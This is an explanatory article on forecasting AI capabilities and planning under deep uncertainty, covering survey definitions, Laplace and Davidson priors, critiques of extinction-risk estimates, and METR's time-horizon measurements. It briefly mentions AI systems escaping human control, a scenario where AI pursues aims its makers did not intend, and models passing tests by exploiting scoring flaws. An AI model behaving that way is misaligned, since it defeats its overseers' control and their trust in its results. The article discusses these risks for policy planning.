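# Forecasting AI capabilities and planning from scenarios under deep uncertainty

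## What is being forecast, and why base rates are missing

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, and how soon effects on society will follow. Researchers do it with surveys, trend lines, models of computing power and prediction markets. For the most capable kinds of AI, their estimates range from the next few years to the next century. Planners who cannot wait for those estimates to converge can instead use scenario planning, in which they describe several different futures and check how a policy would fare in each.

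Governments already make decisions that depend on how AI capabilities develop. In October 2026 the British Chancellor, John Healey, included funding for AI in his first Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists several sums, including an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests new AI systems, £165 million for defences against biological threats and £130 million for two cyber-defence projects. Work on how AI will change jobs gets £10 million a year. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) put the total for AI safety and British technology firms at more than £700 million.

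A related decision is whether to start building a standing ability to respond to AI emergencies now. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* for response plans covering incidents in which an AI system escapes human control. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded in 2025 that the government lacks the powers it would need to intervene in a crisis, a finding Whittaker summarises in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. Powers, staff and rehearsals take years to put in place, so the work is already late if AI that could cause such an emergency is two years away. If it is thirty years away, plans written now will cover systems that are no longer in use by then.

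In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe the harm from preparing too late or too early. Preparing too late can leave dangerous systems in use without safeguards, and everyone will see the failure. Preparing too early does harm that is harder to see, such as compliance costs that big firms can afford but start-ups cannot, or research that nobody pursues. They also warn that a planner can justify almost any level of spending by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

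### Transformative AI, HLMI and AGI

The broadest target is transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used the term for AI that causes a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This defines the AI by its consequences and leaves open what it can do. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. Everyday usage probably adds to the confusion, since consultants call many kinds of business software transformative. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) covers changes of that kind, and even mass surveillance, and places them far below Karnofsky's threshold.

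Forecasters often substitute something easier to measure, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth or the automation of a substantial fraction of cognitive work. These are different events, because firms could automate a great deal of office work without growth rising anywhere near tenfold.

Surveys have defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in different ways. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defined it as machines being able, without human help, to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were told to ignore tasks that are meant to be done by a human, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether HLMI was feasible, regardless of adoption. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the same term for machines that could match an ordinary person in most professions. A system could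 meet the older definition years before the newer one if it still failed at a few tasks or cost more than human workers. HLMI dates from different surveys therefore can't be compared without checking how each survey worded its questions.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. Sarma and colleagues list eight overlapping candidates and mostly use one, close to that in OpenAI's charter, that covers systems able to do most economically valuable work, across many fields, at or above human level. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues instead score AI on ten cognitive abilities borrowed from human intelligence testing, which gave 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5. Some researchers doubt that there is a threshold to forecast, because AI can be expert at one task and poor at a similar one. This objection is weaker against a definition that requires AI to do *every* task, because that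 threshold stays clear however uneven the progress. But the unevenness still makes progress hard to judge, since a system that beats people in 80% of fields may be close to the threshold or far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

### Capability, deployment and social change

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three events that a sentence such as "AGI arrives in 2035" could refer to. A capability exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when firms build that capability into widely used products and working routines. Social transformation begins when the capability has large-scale, measurable effects on productivity, employment, national security or relations between states.

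Two AI forecasts that seem to conflict can both be right because they predict different events. Suppose a computer scientist forecasts "AGI by 2030" and an economist forecasts "no major labour effect until 2045". In 2030 a laboratory finishes a system that does most economically valuable work as well as people do, but keeps it in-house for a year or two for legal or security reasons. Hospitals and insurers then buy it, argue about liability, and slowly rearrange jobs around it, so the employment figures don't move until 2045.

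Fifteen years would be quick compared with electricity. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and Sarma and colleagues point out that a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own roll-out. So the two forecasts can both be right, though they may not be. If the computer scientist also expects the 2030 system to be running half the economy by 2032, then the disagreement with the economist is about more than definitions. People with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often still reach very different conclusions.

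In a well-known result, respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues put even odds on HLMI by 2047, but on "full automation of labour" only by 2116. They were told in both questions to judge feasibility and leave adoption aside, so economic deployment probably does not explain the later date, although Sarma and colleagues attribute it to that. Grace and colleagues do not know what accounts for the 69-year gap, though they suspect the wording.

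The crisis-response decision depends mostly on whether a capability exists. A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous from the day it exists, whether or not anyone sells it. Retraining programmes, by contrast, can respond to employment figures, provided the slow work of legislating for them is already done. When RAND ran wargames on AGI in 2024, the players' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

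### What AI can do in late 2026

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the longest software tasks, in human working time, that the best models can finish alone about half the time. *AI Scenarios 2030* (Government Office for Science, 2026) reports that this length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, with early signs of tasks lasting weeks. The *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (UK Government, 2026) said that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, in testing and without human help, found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems, including critical ones that experts had missed for over two decades. By December, *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) described AI as fast becoming integral to the core operations of American critical infrastructure, with adoption outpacing safeguards. AI's abilities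 remain uneven, and the 12-hour figure does not imply the same independence in other kinds of work.

### Forecasts, timelines and base rates

A forecast states how likely a defined outcome is by a defined date, for example "a 70% chance of rain in Leeds before midnight on Saturday". "It may well rain" is not a forecast in this sense, because no outcome could count against it.

A timeline spreads the probability of an event over a range of dates. For example, a builder might give a 10% chance of finishing a kitchen by Easter, 50% by June and 90% by September. Mathematically, a timeline is a curve *F(t)*, the probability that the event has happened by date *t*, so it never falls as *t* increases. For HLMI, the combined answers that Grace and colleagues collected in 2023 give *F*(2027) = 10% and *F*(2047) = 50%. Reporting only 2047 omits the rest of the curve. An official responsible for emergencies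 may care more about the 10% chance by 2027, about four years after the survey, than about the midpoint.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. Judging her calibration takes many days of forecasts, because the outcome on any one day is almost no evidence.

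A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. If 30 of the last 200 trains on a commuter's line ran late, the base rate for lateness is 15%. The reference class is the set of cases used to calculate it, here the 200 trains. If it is snowing, the commuter might count only the trains that ran on snowy mornings and get 60%.

For trains, collecting more records mostly solves the problem of choosing a reference class. Transformative AI and AGI have no such records because each would be a one-time event, so no forecaster has a history of AGI forecasts that came true or failed. A good record on short-term, well-defined questions, such as whether a model will score above 90% on a certain exam by a certain date, is some evidence of skill, but it does not guarantee calibration on questions about transformative AI or AGI.

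Widening the reference class is of limited help, because the estimate depends largely on which precedents are counted and over what period. If the precedents are the agricultural and industrial revolutions, there have been two in roughly 10,000 years, or a chance of one in 5,000 per year. Counting only the last 300 years leaves one, and a chance of one in 300 per year, about seventeen times higher. Others would compare AI to electricity, or to the earlier waves of AI enthusiasm that ended in "winters" of little progress. All of these choices are defensible. There are disciplined ways to build a starting estimate anyway, but a sceptic need not accept any of them.

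AI forecasts can also change the outcome, unlike a commuter's guess about whether a train will be late. An optimistic forecast can attract money and researchers, and so make the capability arrive sooner.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can calculate the chances, from uncertainty, where they cannot. A fire insurer faces risk because it can estimate fairly well how many houses will burn this year, even though it cannot predict which ones.

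Deep uncertainty is a later and more exact notion. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* and the website of the DMDU Society, the professional association for decision making under deep uncertainty, give nearly the same definition, which is the usual one in the field. It covers cases where the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, what probabilities to put on its inputs, or how to value the outcomes. Any one of these is enough, and AI has all three. Researchers dispute whether AI that speeds up AI research would set off a takeoff, a passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. They also dispute the dates. Prediction markets and computing-based models in early 2026 centred on the 2030s, while the survey median was 2047. An official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may still weigh security against innovation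 differently.

*Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* defines deep uncertainty to include disagreement over prior probabilities, the ones people hold before they look at new evidence. Without a base rate, two people can start with very different priors, accept every measurement of the past year, and still end up with very different probabilities.

The words "cannot agree" in the definition allow each person to have a probability, as some 1,700 researchers did for HLMI, as long as the group has no shared one. In climate research, where a similar dispute is much older, some argue that when experts decline to give probabilities, everybody else invents worse ones. That seems right, and it is a good reason to keep publishing forecasts, though it gives a minister no way to choose among them. METR's measurements settle some arguments about what models can do on software tasks, even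 if they leave the date of any social transformation open. The Government Office for Science's claim that collecting more data cannot resolve uncertainty of this kind is therefore too strong for AI.

### Forecasts and scenarios

A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future. Planners use scenarios to test their plans, usually without giving them probabilities. The Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios for 2030, with names such as Slow Burn and Take-Off. It did not assess how likely each one was, and it expects the real future to mix elements of all five.

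A forecast might give a 10% chance (an illustrative figure) that AI will outperform human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2030, and people could check the outcome in January 2031. The Take-Off scenario combines that outcome with widespread job losses, AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend, and a race in which developers neglect safety. All of these must happen for the scenario to come true, so it can never be more probable than its least probable part. This would be a serious fault in a forecast, but a scenario includes such details to give a department something definite to test its plans against.

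Scenarios also describe effects that a forecast of capability leaves out, such as harm and job losses. In both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI progress slows and machines outperform people at only a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030. Security measures contain most of the harm in Slow Burn, but the same measures are less effective in Open Frontier. Job losses stay within certain sectors in the first scenario and are considerable in the second. Even with a perfect forecast of capability, an official staffing a crisis centre would not know which scenario to prepare for.

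## Starting estimates from reference classes

Dividing past successes by past attempts gives a probability of zero for anything that has never happened, which would have been wrong for every invention just before it was made. Forecasters who want a starting estimate for AGI therefore often use a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far.

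### Laplace's rule

Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, *p*, and assumed that every value of *p* between 0 and 1 was equally likely at the outset. For AGI, a trial is a year of research. If the chance of success in any one year is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and averaging this over all values of *p* gives 1/(*n* + 1). By the same calculation, the chance of *n* + *m* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). To find the chance that *m* more failures will follow *n* known ones, divide 1/(*n* + *m* + 1) by 1/(*n* + 1), which gives (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). Subtracting that from 1 leaves the chance of success within the next *m* years:

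*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

Most histories of AI begin with a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Counting every year from 1956 to 2025 as a failure gives *n* = 70, so the chance of AGI in the ten years from 2026 to 2035 is 10/81, or about 12%. A forecaster could instead start counting in 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin and the current approach to AI began to spread quickly. Then *n* = 14, and the chance is 10/25, or 40%.

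Both starting years are defensible. The case for 2012 is that earlier researchers had much weaker computers and different methods, so their failures are poor evidence about today's prospects. The two forecasters agree on every fact about AI, yet their ten-year estimates differ by a factor of more than three. The rule gives even odds of success within the next *n* + 1 years, which means by 2096 with a 1956 start and by 2040 with a 2012 start. A third forecaster who starts in 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT, gets a 71% chance of success over the same ten years.

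The starting year matters so much because the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year, whichever year that is. Applied in 1956, it would have given a 91% chance of AGI within a decade. It fails in the same way for a building that has stood for a month, giving roughly even odds of demolition within another month, when anyone who knows about buildings would expect it to last decades. The statistician Gelman (2015) argues more generally that the probabilities people derive from priors meant to contain no information tend to be too strong.

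### Davidson's repair

The building example comes from *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. Davidson wanted to know what someone could reasonably have believed about AGI if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much effort was going into AI research and that AGI had not arrived. He kept Laplace's method of learning from failure but lowered the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year of serious effort, from 50%.

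If the first-trial probability is 1/*N*, then in the simplest version of the model the chance of success in the next *m* years, after *n* failures, is *m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1). Laplace's rule is the case where *N* = 2. Davidson's preferred first-trial probability was 1/300, which gives even odds of success within the first 299 years. With *N* = 300, the chance of AGI from 2026 to 2035 is 2.6% for a forecaster who starts in 1956 and 3.1% for one who starts in 2012. The start date matters much less than under Laplace's rule because seventy failures are roughly what a forecaster who began at one in 300 would expect, but would greatly surprise one who began at one in two.

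The forecast now depends mostly on the first-trial probability rather than the starting year. Davidson called this probability the most important input and the hardest to determine. He estimated it by looking at other things people have tried to do.

### Which cases to count

Davidson used four reference classes. The first was ambitious technologies that an established scientific field is trying to build. He listed eleven past successes, which took a median of 75 years, and lowered his probability estimate because the list left out fields that failed. The second was technologies that transformed work and society, of which he counted two. The third was all the high-impact technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020. Here he capped the probability so that the method would not imply too many arrivals per decade. The fourth was famous mathematical conjectures, which had the best data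 but which he thought were the least relevant.

The final column below applies the formula to his estimates, counting the 70 years from 1956 to 2025 as failures.

| Reference class | Davidson's first-trial probability | Chance of AGI, 2026–2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious research goals, optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 7.8% |
| Ambitious research goals, conservative estimate | 1/300 | 2.6% |
| Ambitious research goals, lower bound | 1/3,000 | 0.3% |
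| Technologies that transformed society | below 1/130 | below 4.8% |
| High-impact technologies under development in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 5.6% |
| Mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 4.0% |

This spread reflects the reference-class problem, which is that the data don't determine which class to use. Davidson's reviewers suggested several more classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead cheaply into gold. Another was the time between the first idea of a technology and a working version, which is about a century for computers, if one counts from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing, and more than two thousand years for flight.

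General-purpose technologies, which spread through a whole economy, give a higher estimate. Counting steam power, electricity and the computer over the past 300 years gives one per century, or roughly a 10% chance of another in the next ten years. But the next one could be something other than AGI, so this is at best an upper bound. And if AGI would change more than any of these three did, none of them is a true precedent for it.

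A pessimist could use earlier predictions of human-level AI as the reference class, since every one whose date has passed has failed. If there were ten such failures (an illustrative number), Laplace's rule would give the next prediction a one in twelve chance of coming true. This class measures how badly people have guessed, so the estimate would be the same however capable the best AI model was.

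Davidson thought ambitious research goals were the most relevant reference class. That seems right, because the main reason to expect AGI is that a large, well-funded field is trying to build it. But even within this class, his estimates span a sixtyfold range, from 1/50 to 1/3,000, depending on what counts as ambitious and how many failed fields are missing from the list.

### What counts as a try

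A calendar year is an odd unit of effort, since far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson therefore also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total years of work AI researchers had ever done, or as a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone had used to develop a single AI system. He used percentages because nobody knows even roughly how much effort AGI needs. Under the second definition, a rise from one million units of computing power to ten million contains as many trials (about 231) as a rise from ten million to a hundred million.

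Measuring time by researcher effort or computing power instead of calendar years raises the probability of AGI because both were growing fast. The number of AI papers had risen by about 11% a year, against about 4% for the American research workforce overall. Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 was 4% with calendar years, 8% with researcher effort and 15% with computing power. The 15% estimate was higher partly because he gave half the weight to versions with a very recent starting date.

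He then mixed the three, gave an initial weight of 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. His central estimate for 2100 was 20%. He said he set the weights by intuition. The year 2036 came from a 2016 statement by Karnofsky, who gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years.

### Objections and later evidence

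Davidson assumed that every trial has the same chance of success. But research builds up in stages, so AGI was much less likely in 1957 than in 1997. He also tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. After a few decades, these models gave results within a factor of two of the simple model's, because he assumed no knowledge of how many steps remained. One reviewer still thought the report gave too little attention to changing conditions, since each breakthrough would alter the odds, and so would a war or a government hostile to AI research.

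The same reviewer objected to using a single probability. A coin known to be fair and a coin that might be biased in either direction both get 50% for heads, yet a sensible person would bet differently on them after seeing five heads in a row. Likewise, an estimate of 8% alone doesn't show how firmly anyone holds it. Davidson's range of 1% to 18% helps a little, though its ends are judgements too.

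The model's most serious limitation is that it deliberately leaves out all evidence about how close AI is to AGI and how quickly it is improving. In 2021 Davidson thought this made the near-term figures too high, because AI was nowhere near conducting scientific research or running a company. He suggested that readers who were sure AGI would not arrive by 2025 count the years until then as failures in advance. This lowered the central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

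By late 2026 the omission matters in the opposite direction, because the model doesn't account for the task lengths that METR measures, which grew from minutes to hours in two years. Davidson also said that anyone who trusts expert surveys should move their estimate towards them, and surveys now give earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. It would therefore be a mistake to quote the 4.6%, a starting point from 2021, as a current forecast.

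How far to move from a starting estimate depends on how much more likely the new evidence is if AGI is near than if it is not. Suppose that the progress since 2021 is ten times as likely in a world that gets AGI by 2036 as in one that does not (an invented figure). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, then multiplies the odds by ten, so a starting estimate of 4.6% becomes about 33%. A sceptic who started at 1% would end at 9%, and an optimist who started at 18% would end at 69%.

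### The argument that such numbers should not guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should ignore numerical estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise. They object when a state relies on an estimate that nobody can justify to the people affected and restricts what those people may do, for instance by limiting the open release of AI models. They see only three ways to justify an estimate to a sceptic: induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, and trust in a forecaster's judgement.

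Estimating risk from past cases works well for car insurance, where changing the set of past accidents might change the estimate by 20%. For extinction by AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these cases bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a count of deaths from AI so far would probably yield a tiny risk of extinction, but would describe present systems rather than the future ones people worry about.

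This argument is convincing for extinction but less so for the arrival of AGI, since past research efforts at least attempted something similar. The classes in the table give poor estimates, but they make near-certainty in either direction hard to defend without evidence about AI itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor use asteroids to show what deduction would require. Astronomers have records of thousands of small impacts and a physical relationship between an asteroid's size and how often one that large hits the Earth, so they can estimate the frequency of impacts nobody has seen. AI has no comparable theory. Some forecasters assume that AGI would need about as much computation as a human brain, but this premise is far shakier and has no bearing on whether people would keep control. AI does have partial regularities, such as scaling laws, which are the observed relationships between the resources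 used to train a model and its performance. Sarma and colleagues count scaling laws among the inputs with real predictive value. They help forecasters predict capabilities but add little to estimates of danger.

The remaining source of estimates is judgement. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, AI experts and people with strong forecasting records spent months trying to persuade each other. The median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the forecasters. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave figures close to zero.

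Narayanan and Kapoor think a good track record can't help to choose between them here, as it normally would. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never states a figure below 1%. Telling the two apart by their average scores would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring method and a trillion under another.

The calculation is less damaging than it looks, because it mixes rare events with common ones. Suppose someone picks out a thousand unrelated events to which a forecaster gave a 1% chance. About ten should happen, and if none does, the forecaster's estimates were clearly too high. But that record is evidence about AI only if skill at forecasting those events carries over to forecasting extinction, so the difficulty is again in choosing the reference class.

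Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. They say that people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field, and that unsure forecasters will choose the upper end of a range because a common scoring method sets no limit on the penalty for giving zero probability to something that happens. The second argument is weak, because an unbiased forecaster can also arrive at a number near the top of the range. Someone torn equally between one in ten and one in 10,000 should say about 5%, since the correct probability for a single event is the average of the two. That is half the higher figure but 500 times the lower one.

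### Replies

A government that refuses to state a probability still acts as if it had one. Suppose the extra £120 million for Britain's AI Security Institute would cut the chance of a £100 billion disaster by a tenth (the tenth and the £100 billion are invented figures). On a simple cost-benefit test, the money is worth spending if the chance of disaster is above 1.2%. By spending the money or refusing to, the Treasury acts as if it had judged the chance to be above or below that threshold.

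This works only if the Treasury weighs average costs against average benefits. It could spend the money to limit its worst regrets, or refuse because it can't justify the tax, and neither choice would reveal a probability. Still, the calculation narrows the question, because two officials who would never agree on a probability may both be sure that it is above 1.2%. In the psychologist Gary Marcus's newsletter, a researcher who models AI risk recommended starting from such thresholds, because the probability of catastrophe matters only in relation to particular decisions.

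A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied that uncertainty about existential risk also weakens the case against restricting AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions as likely to increase the risk, but it is hard to see how anyone could be confident of that if the risk can't be estimated. They favour policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader reasonably asked that the policies also do good if the risk is high.

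Another reader objected that AI risk, unlike the risk of an asteroid strike, has no clear baseline for what happens if nobody intervenes, and that better data would not supply one. Companies work on making their AI systems controllable anyway, because they need a product people will buy. A single probability of extinction therefore depends on unstated guesses about what everyone will do. A minister would learn more from two conditional forecasts, one with a proposed policy and one without it.

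Experts can express uncertainty without giving probabilities. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that experts' guesses may be the best available evidence on catastrophe, but recommends that policymakers also use other ways of expressing uncertainty.

Narayanan and Kapoor say their objection is empirical and that better evidence could in theory overcome it. They already accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark scores and economic effects, because these events are common enough for a forecaster to earn a reputation, but they object to the choice of milestone. When they wrote, more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a combined 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but not with how the question defined intelligence. It used graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science,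 and they did not think passing these exams would show whether AI could replace a single worker.

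## Extrapolating measured capability

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) proposes measuring a model by its 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. This unit is closer to work than an exam score is. Unlike a percentage, it also has no upper limit, so forecasters can fit a line to the horizons of past models and extend it.

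### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by paying people to do the tasks. In early 2026 it had about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from one second to more than twenty hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. Their attempts failed when they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours, as a review of the 2025 paper explains.

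METR then takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. Times of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours instead of two and a half. If nobody completed the task, a researcher estimates its length.

Each AI model attempts every task several times, using software that lets it act on a computer. METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and looks for passes that the model got by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

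The next step is to fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. If *t* is the time a person needs for a task and *h* is the model's 50% horizon, METR takes the model's chance of success to be

*P* = σ(β(ln *h* − ln *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

This simplifies to *P* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits *h* and β to each model's passes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. For any other success rate *p*, the horizon is *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

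A model with a 50% horizon of two hours and β = 0.86 has an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. That is one-fifth of the 50% horizon, roughly the ratio METR found in 2025. The same curve gives the model a 36% chance of completing a four-hour task and a 12% chance of completing a twenty-hour one.

These percentages partly reflect differences between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it passed about a third on every attempt and failed another third on every attempt. A firm that wanted it for one job might therefore have found it either reliable or useless.

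Finally, METR plots the horizons of record-setting models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates, so that steady doubling appears as a straight line. If the horizon doubles every *D* months, it grows from *h*₀ to *h*₀ × 2^(*m*/*D*) in *m* months.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work unattended. AI models usually finish the tasks they pass several times faster than people do. The human times come from people who had never seen the project, so a two-hour task is one a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

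### The measurements so far

The 2025 paper reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It had risen from two seconds for GPT-2 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. In January 2026 METR revised its estimates in *Time Horizon 1.1*, after expanding the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increasing the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
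|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, with original estimates for models before 2023 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Progress looks faster in recent years whichever tasks METR uses, but the choice of tasks affects the estimated rate. When METR revised its task set, the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. Doubling times for short periods are fragile because they are based on few models. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025.

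METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months and that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

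Doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold rise each year. Early in 2026, the post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies were rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and could not keep doing so for long once this training took up a sizeable share of their computing budgets. The November figure does not yet show that slowdown.

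Some of the earlier acceleration may come from measuring horizons in human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimates the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It finds that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On METR's revised figures, the best models crossed this easier range between GPT-4 in 2023, at under 4 minutes, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, at an hour, which exaggerates any trend that starts in 2023 or 2024.

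It does not account for the growth since then. Going from one hour in February 2025 to a 40-hour week in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, takes 5.3 doublings in 19 months, or one every 3.6 months.

### From twelve hours to a working month

Suppose a planner in February 2026 wanted to know when AI would be able to do tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours. The longest measured horizon was then 12 hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. To reach 167 hours, the horizon would have to grow 13.9-fold, or double about 3.8 times.

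This takes about 27 months, until May 2028, if the doubling time is seven months, and about 14 months, until April 2027, if it is 3.6 months. A government that needs two years to recruit and train an emergency team would have enough time only at the slower rate, with about three months to spare.

By September 2026, seven months later, the horizon would have been 24 hours at the old rate and 46 at the new one. The reported horizon was about 40 hours, a working week, which is much closer to the new rate. This is a weak test, because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime and the 3.6-month estimate presumably draws on some of the same recent models. Month-long tasks are 2.1 doublings beyond 40 hours, so a planner who starts from there would expect them in spring 2027 at the new rate and around the end of 2027 at the old one.

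Cotra (2026), who works at METR, made a similar calculation in January, before Opus 4.6 came out. She expected a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she thought the 24-hour estimate was much too low.

### Why the measurement weakens near the ceiling

METR estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time, so it needs tasks long enough for the model to fail. By February 2026 it had few left. Cotra counted 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few failures, METR's 12-hour estimate for the model had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the new rate, models would reach month-long tasks in 18 months from a starting point of 5.3 hours, or in 5 months from 66 hours.

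METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the lengths of the rest. In May 2026 it added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The 12-hour figure already includes a correction. Until March 2026, METR's curve-fitting mistakenly included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow and raised the estimated horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less, so the mistake had made progress look a little faster than it was.

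Even without the penalty, the shape of the logistic curve distorts the horizon estimate. When METR refitted the curve as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this assumed record was better than its real one. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures on them make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

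Another possible source of error is contamination, where test questions or their answers get into a model's training data and the model can pass from memory. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and without them the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference comes from a few machine-learning tasks on which it did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are genuine because the model is good at that type of problem elsewhere. That seems plausible, but even if the scores are genuine, a handful of tasks can shift the horizon by hours.

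The human timings are noisy too. METR estimates that four out of five human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Because of this noise, the longest time estimates are likely to be too high. Correcting for this might lower the top horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found a bias in the opposite direction. METR averages only the successful human times, which underestimates the length of tasks that most people failed. Accounting for the failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

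These errors matter less for the trend than for any single horizon. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every horizon is twice as long as it should be, the trend line keeps its slope and the forecast date moves by one doubling time. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, for instance if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for that.

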